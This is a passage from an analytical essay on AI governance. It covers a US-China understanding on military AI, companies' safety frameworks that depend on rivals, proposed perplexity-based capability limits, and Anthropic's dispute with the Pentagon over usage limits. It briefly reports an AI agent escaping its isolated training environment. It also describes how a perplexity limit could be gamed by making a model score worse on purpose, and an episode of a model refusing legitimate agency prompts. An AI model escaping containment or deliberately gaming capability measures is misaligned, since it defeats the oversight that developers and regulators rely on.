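China's published accounts do not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it could also apply to civilian AI such as chatbots. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump proposed cooperation on superintelligence, and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Neither report mentions military decisions. China has confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel, which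 Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced in September.

Neither government appears to have published a text of the Shenzhen understanding or a procedure for checking it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither had explained how it would work. In the interview, Bessent did not define "involved" or "major", or say whether one side's breach would release the other. Under Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, it would not.

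The US and China have remained rivals despite the understanding. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the meeting that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to put the understanding in writing.

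### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar promise in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese summaries of the meeting both included this promise, so each side publicly committed to it. However, the two sides did not agree on inspections or on what human control requires.

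The nuclear promise is nonetheless easier to believe, because a leader has strong reasons to keep it whatever the rival does. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government that let software answer such a warning could destroy its own country by mistake, and its leader would have given up the most important decision in the state. This looks much more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. The United States, Britain and France had already declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so the statement required no change of policy from Biden, but China's public agreement was new.

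Even here, the human decision could become a formality. If software assessed the warning, recommended a response and left the president a few minutes to approve it, the president might be in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

Battlefield drones give commanders weaker reasons for restraint than nuclear weapons do. When a drone picks the wrong target, the people who suffer are usually strangers to the commander who sent it, and where the enemy is jamming signals, removing the pilot brings a large and immediate advantage. An army also makes thousands of targeting decisions, whereas no state has decided to use a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Bessent's narrow version, about launching major operations, is fairly close to the nuclear case, but his broad version is not.

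### Is an unverified promise worth having?

The narrow promise is easy to keep because neither president is likely to want software to start a war, and each may worry that the other's generals are building systems that could. Officials can cite a public commitment when they object to such a system at home. A state's own institutions can also restrain it, as in *Hamdan*, and suppliers can add limits, as Anthropic did by refusing some military uses of its models. If the promise also leads the two militaries to discuss which systems worry them most, it may prevent some misunderstandings even without inspections.

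The objection is that a state can also make this kind of promise without giving anything up, so the promise is weak evidence that the state will keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the general point in 1990. In the earlier stag hunt, with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a state that plans to break the rule gets 2 if its rival keeps the rule and 1 if its rival breaks it. Even that state wants its rival to keep the rule, so it would promise restraint whatever it intended to do. Ratifying a treaty with inspections is better evidence of intent, because a state that plans to cheat has something to lose by accepting inspections.

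An unverified promise may also bind the two sides unequally. In the United States, members of Congress, journalists and contractors' employees have some chance of exposing a secret breach. Outsiders have far fewer ways to learn what the Chinese military does. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of detection per round is 30% for an American breach and 2% for a Chinese one. With the payoffs from the repeated game, the promise would deter the United States from cheating for any T up to 8.4, but China only up to 3.36. Some American officials would conclude that they should promise nothing, though American institutions could also make the United States a more credible partner. China also has reason to distrust American promises, since much of what the American military does with AI is classified.

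The importance of the objection depends on what the leaders promised. If the promise covers only the decision to launch major operations, a side that keeps it gives up almost nothing, even if the other cheats, so it is probably worth having. If it covers every strike, a side that keeps it could lose many of its drones to jamming while a cheating rival's drones get through. No army should count on a rival to keep that version. More likely, both sides would build drones that can operate without a pilot, but would keep a pilot in control for as long as the link holds. The promise would then restrict how the weapons are used but not whether states have them, like the Geneva Protocol.

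The two governments could improve the promise without opening any software to inspection. They could define what counts as a major operation and say what the human has to decide. They could also agree to answer questions about suspicious strikes through the new incident channel, each keeping sealed records to support its answers. A government could still lie, but it would have to commit to a specific account that later evidence might contradict.

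## Company pledges: safety rules that depend on what competitors do

The Shenzhen understanding leaves open whether one government's breach would release the other from it. Several AI companies have been more explicit in their published safety rules, which set out what they may do if a competitor takes less care.

### What a safety framework requires

These rules appear in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. In them, a developer names dangerous abilities and commits to precautions if one of its models acquires them. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, calls such promises if-then commitments and notes that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

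The developer first tests the model. To learn whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes measuring how much the model raises the novices' success rate. If 10% succeed without it and 30% with it, the model has tripled that rate.

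The developer then compares the results with a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make known routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while developing it. Safeguards might include blocking dangerous requests, watching accounts for misuse, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft.

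Some of the rules also cover internal deployment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its GPT-6 Astra model. He also concedes that leading developers "largely set their own rules". Developers choose their own thresholds, run many of the tests and decide whether their safeguards are good enough, although some American states now require large developers to publish their frameworks.

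### When a rival takes less care

When OpenAI announced the 2025 revision, it said that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made their rules depend on rivals in other ways.

| Policy | What the company may do if a rival does not follow suit |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state |
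| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards, but acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Decide whether to adopt its own protocols in light of whether others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its safeguards, but confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Carry on without a general duty to pause alone, but delay development if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

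The argument for lowering safeguards is about marginal risk, the harm that one more unsafe model adds. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, a criminal OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. This argument is persuasive for one company, but every company can use it in turn. Suppose the first unguarded model adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster and each later one adds 0.2 points. Each later company can fairly call its own contribution small, but five later models together double the added risk.

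OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival still allows large cuts to its safeguards if the rival's are weak. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and the rival's 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and keep the promise. The main constraint is therefore a further condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. Outsiders can at least see what triggers the clause, because other companies' releases are public. Google DeepMind's wording has no specific trigger, so an outsider would find it hard to tell when the company was using it.

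Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its 2023 policy required it to pause training if its models outpaced its ability to make them safe, whatever ordinary competitors did. By February 2026 it was arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

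In the same month, Anthropic nevertheless voluntarily delayed its next model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Such a delay may do as much for safety as one that a policy requires, but competitors can rely on it less because Anthropic can decide differently next time.

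Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In *AI*, a newsletter post relaying Reuters, Parekh (2026) compares this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters, since Anthropic is asking for a wait four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too. Anthropic may also have chosen 14 days because it was testing a new procedure.

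### OpenAI's pause and proposal

In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. On 9 September, Lehane promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked with staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

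OpenAI then paused without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. The August slowdown may have been the start of the same pause or a separate one.

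The September pause is decent evidence that a company will sometimes hold back on its own. However, OpenAI had just lost control of an agent, so it had reasons to stop regardless of what others did. It was also short of computing capacity and had frozen new sign-ups for its $200-a-month subscription, so a break in training may have set it back less than usual.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. OpenAI argued that without shared limits, cautious labs would fall behind.

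Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A company cannot tell whether a rival has broken the limit unless the limit is a specific number, and if nobody is responsible for checking, q in the repeated game depends on leaks and guesswork. If the only penalty is that the other companies abandon the limit too, it will not deter a company that expects to win an open race.

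Some of these gaps could be filled later. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a new foundation, Appia, that will write specifications for third parties to use when checking whether a developer meets a standard. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) observes that OpenAI's proposal, unlike Amodei's, leaves out the government. But Lehane had called for mandatory federal rules in September, so OpenAI had not rejected government involvement.

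### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a limit with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a passage has two tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16. With two tokens, perplexity is the square root of the inverse of that product, so here it is the square root of 16, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity. For example, if it gave both correct tokens a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2.

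For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Researchers usually report its logarithm, also known as pretraining loss. In the example the natural logarithm falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives OpenAI's perplexity scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.8 for its newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these figures are logarithms; perplexity itself cannot be below 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.2.

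Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure a week before Altman and Brockman's post. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. A measure of prediction therefore tracks the source of many abilities at once. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points out that pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

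The number chosen for a limit would matter a great deal because the score is now falling much faster. Cotra and Denain calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If a limit were set 0.04 below a company's latest score, the company would reach it in about three months at the new rate, compared with almost two years at the old one.

Comparing companies' models is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently (O'Shei, 2026, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. That gap is as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem,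 provided that every company used the same text.

Outsiders also cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement, because it tested its models on its own private code. If it published the code, companies could train on it, making the score meaningless. A neutral tester could keep a text secret and run each company's models on it, but would need access to some of the companies' most valuable unreleased systems.

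### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures. He objects to basing a limit on loss because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant, because loss does not depend on that stage.

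A limit based on loss can miss large gains in capability, as OpenAI's own models show. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have restrained OpenAI in those years, even though its models learned to reason through hard problems.

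In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on pretraining would slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the overall open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

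A limit on pre-training perplexity would be easy to game, because a company trying to stay within it would want its model to score worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z. If it gave a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ to one token in every thousand, its average loss would rise by 0.2, enough to cancel the whole improvement since GPT-3.5. An inspector who looked at individual tokens would catch this trick, but might miss subtler ones.

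Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would use it alongside other measures, and Pachocki also wrote of "perplexity and other measurements". He acknowledged that companies are difficult to compare and that progress also happens outside pretraining. The two companies therefore disagree less than it first appears, mostly about how much to rely on one number.

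Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how a company deploys its models. One developer might offer customers a closely monitored chatbot, while another might run 10,000 copies of an equally capable model on AI research with few restrictions. The two models could have the same perplexity score. O'Shei writes that the score cannot show what an agent will do "when handed an API key", the credential that lets it operate other software. To enforce a limit on internal deployment, an inspector would need to know how many copies were running, what they were doing and which systems they could reach.

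### Statements that several companies signed

AI companies have made shared commitments before, but none so far has set a limit. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter that Constantin counts among the earlier calls behind OpenAI's proposal. The signatures do not commit their employers to anything, but employees can embarrass their managers or resign, and companies that compete for the same researchers have to take that seriously.

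The White House accord of 29 September was a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

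Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had joined the American accord six weeks earlier, so they evidently do not object to all voluntary statements. Their absence matters less to OpenAI and Anthropic than it would if the pledge set a real limit, because a company gives up little market share by sharing an alert.

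### What competition law allows

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing not to sell something, which is what developers would be doing if they agreed to hold back their best models. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to reduce output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. European Union law specifically lists agreements that limit production or technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

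A safety motive is a weak defence in American antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978, holding that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The case for slowing an AI race relies on a similar claim, that competition leads developers to neglect safety.

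Developers have legally safer options. They can write technical safety standards together, although a court may still examine how they did it. They can jointly lobby Congress for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law protects appeals to government. Each can also adopt a limit by itself, since similar behaviour is not illegal without an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as labs individually adopting common limits.

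Public conditional offers carry more antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that the company would stop undercutting its rival if the rival stayed away from Valassis's customers, and would otherwise resume the price war. The Federal Trade Commission considered this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. If Altman announced that OpenAI would withhold its next model for as long as Google withheld its own, he would be making much the same kind of offer, but about safety instead of prices.

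The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue. A law requiring the limit would give companies much firmer protection. Competition law is a real obstacle to a private pact, though a company that did not want one could also use it as an excuse.

### Bargaining or waiting

Repeated-game theory partly supports conditional pledges, because rivals have something to lose by ignoring a company's limit only if the company would respond by dropping it. The same kind of threat helped keep Britain and Germany from using gas against each other in the Second World War.

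But Britain and Germany were both already refraining. A company can promise to keep a limit now and reconsider if a rival breaks it, or it can promise to adopt the limit once its rivals do. If every company makes the second promise, none of them ever has to adopt the limit to keep its word.

It can be reasonable for a company to hold back first. Suppose that all companies are racing, with the earlier payoffs of R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and δ = 0.9. A company that holds back alone for one round loses P−S = 1. If its rival then joins it permanently, the company gains R−P in every later round, which has a present value of δ(R−P)/(1−δ) = 18. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival responds is above about 6%. If holding back alone would be ruinous, with S = −8, the loss is 9 and the chance has to be at least 50%. So a company can sensibly offer a short delay to a rival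 it hardly trusts, but not a long delay that might put the company out of business.

Companies have reciprocated when the first step was small. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses although he knew they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's, "responding in kind". In September, Anthropic's chief executive had called for outside evaluators with employee-like access (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic adopted them on its own, and the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Both measures were far smaller steps than a pause, and the accord might have included evaluators even if Anthropic had not adopted them first.

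The record on pauses is less encouraging, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work for their own reasons, and neither presented its delay as a first step for a named rival to match. Stanciuc reports that Altman told a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 clause, unless Altman meant that each company should maintain some minimum regardless of its rivals and let only the more expensive precautions depend on them. Anthropic's 14 days roughly fit that pattern, compared with the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require.

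Rivals may also distrust whoever proposes the limit. Karpf (2026), replying to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A common limit could preserve the leader's advantage, so a competitor that is behind might refuse it even if it shares the leader's fears. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

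On paper, OpenAI's 2025 clause is closer to bargaining than to waiting, because its safeguards apply until a rival does something specific and visible. Google DeepMind's wording and Anthropic's 2026 policy make waiting easier, since a company can nearly always argue that its lead is too small to justify a delay. OpenAI's November proposal also leaves everyone free to wait. To turn it into an offer, OpenAI could name a limit, keep to it for a fixed period such as three months, and say what evidence from its rivals would persuade it to continue.

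## Anthropic and the Pentagon: one supplier's limits and its rivals' offers

A company can also act alone by writing a limit into its contracts and insisting on it. Anthropic did this with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department then barred Anthropic from its supply chain and turned to other developers.

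### The contract and the ultimatum

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, reconstructs the negotiations. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always prohibited the two uses. The department had seen no security risk in these prohibitions and, while they applied, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

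In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two limits. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

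Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

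### Who should decide what the military may do

The department's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use or refuse to fund it, but the public has no such control over Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection applies whatever the limits are. Another supplier might forbid using its model to defend Taiwan, and a commander who relied on six suppliers would have to check each plan against six sets of limits.

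The department also worried about losing a tool during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Even so, a commander would want to know before a raid how a supplier interprets its own terms.

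Anthropic defended the two limits differently. For the limit on lethal autonomous warfare, it said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This is like an aircraft maker's warning not to fly above a certain altitude, and the maker probably knows the product better than the buyer.

Amodei argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. The agencies never had enough analysts to turn these records into a profile of every citizen, but a language model could do much of that work. A promise to act lawfully may therefore permit more than legislators considered. Two civil liberties groups supported Anthropic with a brief on how much data the department and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

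The department's objection applies more strongly to the surveillance limit, because that limit puts a company's judgement in place of Congress's on a political question. But a seller that declines a term does not overrule anyone if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Neither side disputes that, and they went to court over whether the department could also label the company a security risk.

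### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so two courts heard the case.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk it covers** | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
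| **Court** | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who spent much of it complaining about Anthropic's statements to the press. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department remained free to choose its AI vendor.

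The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

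The second ruling keeps Anthropic out of the department's systems. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

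The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed Claude from Maven Smart System, the Palantir software it uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. Anthropic could therefore win every remaining appeal and still not regain the department as a customer.

### What the rivals agreed to

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order and published some of the wording. Altman later conceded that the company had rushed, and within days OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance. In April *The Information*, a technology news site, reported the terms of a classified agreement with Google.

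| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, but the model may not "independently direct" weapons where law or department policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose, but not intended for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Not intended for mass surveillance without the same oversight |
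| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | All lawful uses |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to the department's own rules. Since the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack, policy may rarely require the kind of control the clause describes. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing, which would at least stop it from loosening them later. The surveillance clause is closer to Anthropic's, since it also covers personal data bought from brokers. However, the word "intentionally" could still allow incidental collection of Americans' data. Google's reported terms also deny the company any right to veto lawful operations.

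OpenAI's more substantial limit is technical. It agreed to run its models only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so this rules out the use that jamming most encourages, which is having the model control the drone after the link is cut. The cloud model could still pick targets before take-off or while the link held.

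Amodei was unimpressed. In an internal memo that later leaked, he called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater".

### How a supplier can enforce a limit

A supplier has four main ways to enforce a limit on use, and a classified network weakens all of them.

A supplier can train its model to refuse some requests. Refusals are trained into the model's weights, so they work on any network without monitoring. In 2025 commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But a model has only the information in the task it is given. If an analyst asks it to match two lists of phone numbers, it may be unable to tell that the lists cover half the country. The Pentagon also tests each version before approving it and can reject one that refuses too much. A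 customer that holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Monitoring an account can reveal harmful activity that a single prompt does not. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect such activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though he said that such a use would not have crossed either limit.

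Engineers on site could restore some of that visibility. OpenAI said its staff with security clearances would help the department and monitor how it used the models. These engineers may notice misuse in their own projects, but the military shares secrets only with people who need them for their jobs, so it can keep the engineers away from other projects. If they saw a breach, secrecy law would limit whom they could tell, and might bar them from telling their own managers. The department can also withdraw their access.

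A supplier's last resort is to end the contract, which OpenAI says it could do if the government broke the terms. But the supplier must first learn of the breach, and ending the contract does not switch off a model already running on the customer's network. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed Claude. The supplier can withhold the next version, which is a serious loss when models improve every few months, but only if the government does not compel it to supply one. Hegseth had threatened to compel supply, and he directed Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months after he had banned it.

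Anthropic's limits therefore depended almost entirely on the customer's promise to follow them. Lin noted that the company could not enforce them technologically, and in the repeated game its chance of detecting a breach (q) was near zero. This helped Anthropic in California, because a supplier can hardly sabotage a deployed model it cannot access. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, being better able to enforce a limit through training makes a supplier look more like a supply chain risk.

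### When a customer can switch

Suppose Claude is worth 100 a year to the department for the work Anthropic allows, and a rival's model is worth 90 for the same work. The rival also allows the uses Anthropic forbids, which are worth another 15, and switching costs 20 once. The department gains 5 a year by switching, so the switch takes four years to pay off. If the rival's model improves to 98, the gain rises to 13 a year and the switch pays off in under two years. A supplier's limit holds for as long as its product stays sufficiently better than its rivals' or is hard enough to replace.

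The department took about six months to switch from Claude. It could not switch immediately because Claude was reportedly the only AI system in its classified cloud in March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. But Hegseth had told Amodei that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, and others did step in.

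A developer can still win back a customer if its model is far enough ahead of its rivals' models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it that month.

Buying from two suppliers weakens a limit further. In the example, the department could keep Claude for the permitted work and use the rival for the rest, for a total of 115. The real department did not do this, although it would have been cheaper than replacing Claude everywhere. Its spokesman had said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the limits were not blocking any operation the department wanted to carry out, and it was fighting over who sets the terms.

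Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's limits ever prevented anything, because the department's use of AI is largely classified and they cannot compare what it did with Claude to what it has done since. The department is also an exceptionally powerful buyer. An insurance company that disliked Anthropic's terms could switch suppliers too, but it could not threaten Anthropic's business with other customers. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they all stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

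The limits would have constrained the department more if every supplier had insisted on them. Anthropic's stand may have made its rivals slightly more willing to do so. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause under public criticism, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in support of Anthropic.

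The designation, however, gives a supplier that privately shares Anthropic's concerns a strong reason not to raise them. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Competition law also makes it risky for suppliers to refuse together. Congress could avoid both problems by forbidding the two uses itself, since a statute would bind the department whichever model it bought.

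## State law: a common authority over rival developers

A statute can bind every developer in a market at once, unlike a contract or a company's own pledge. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies.

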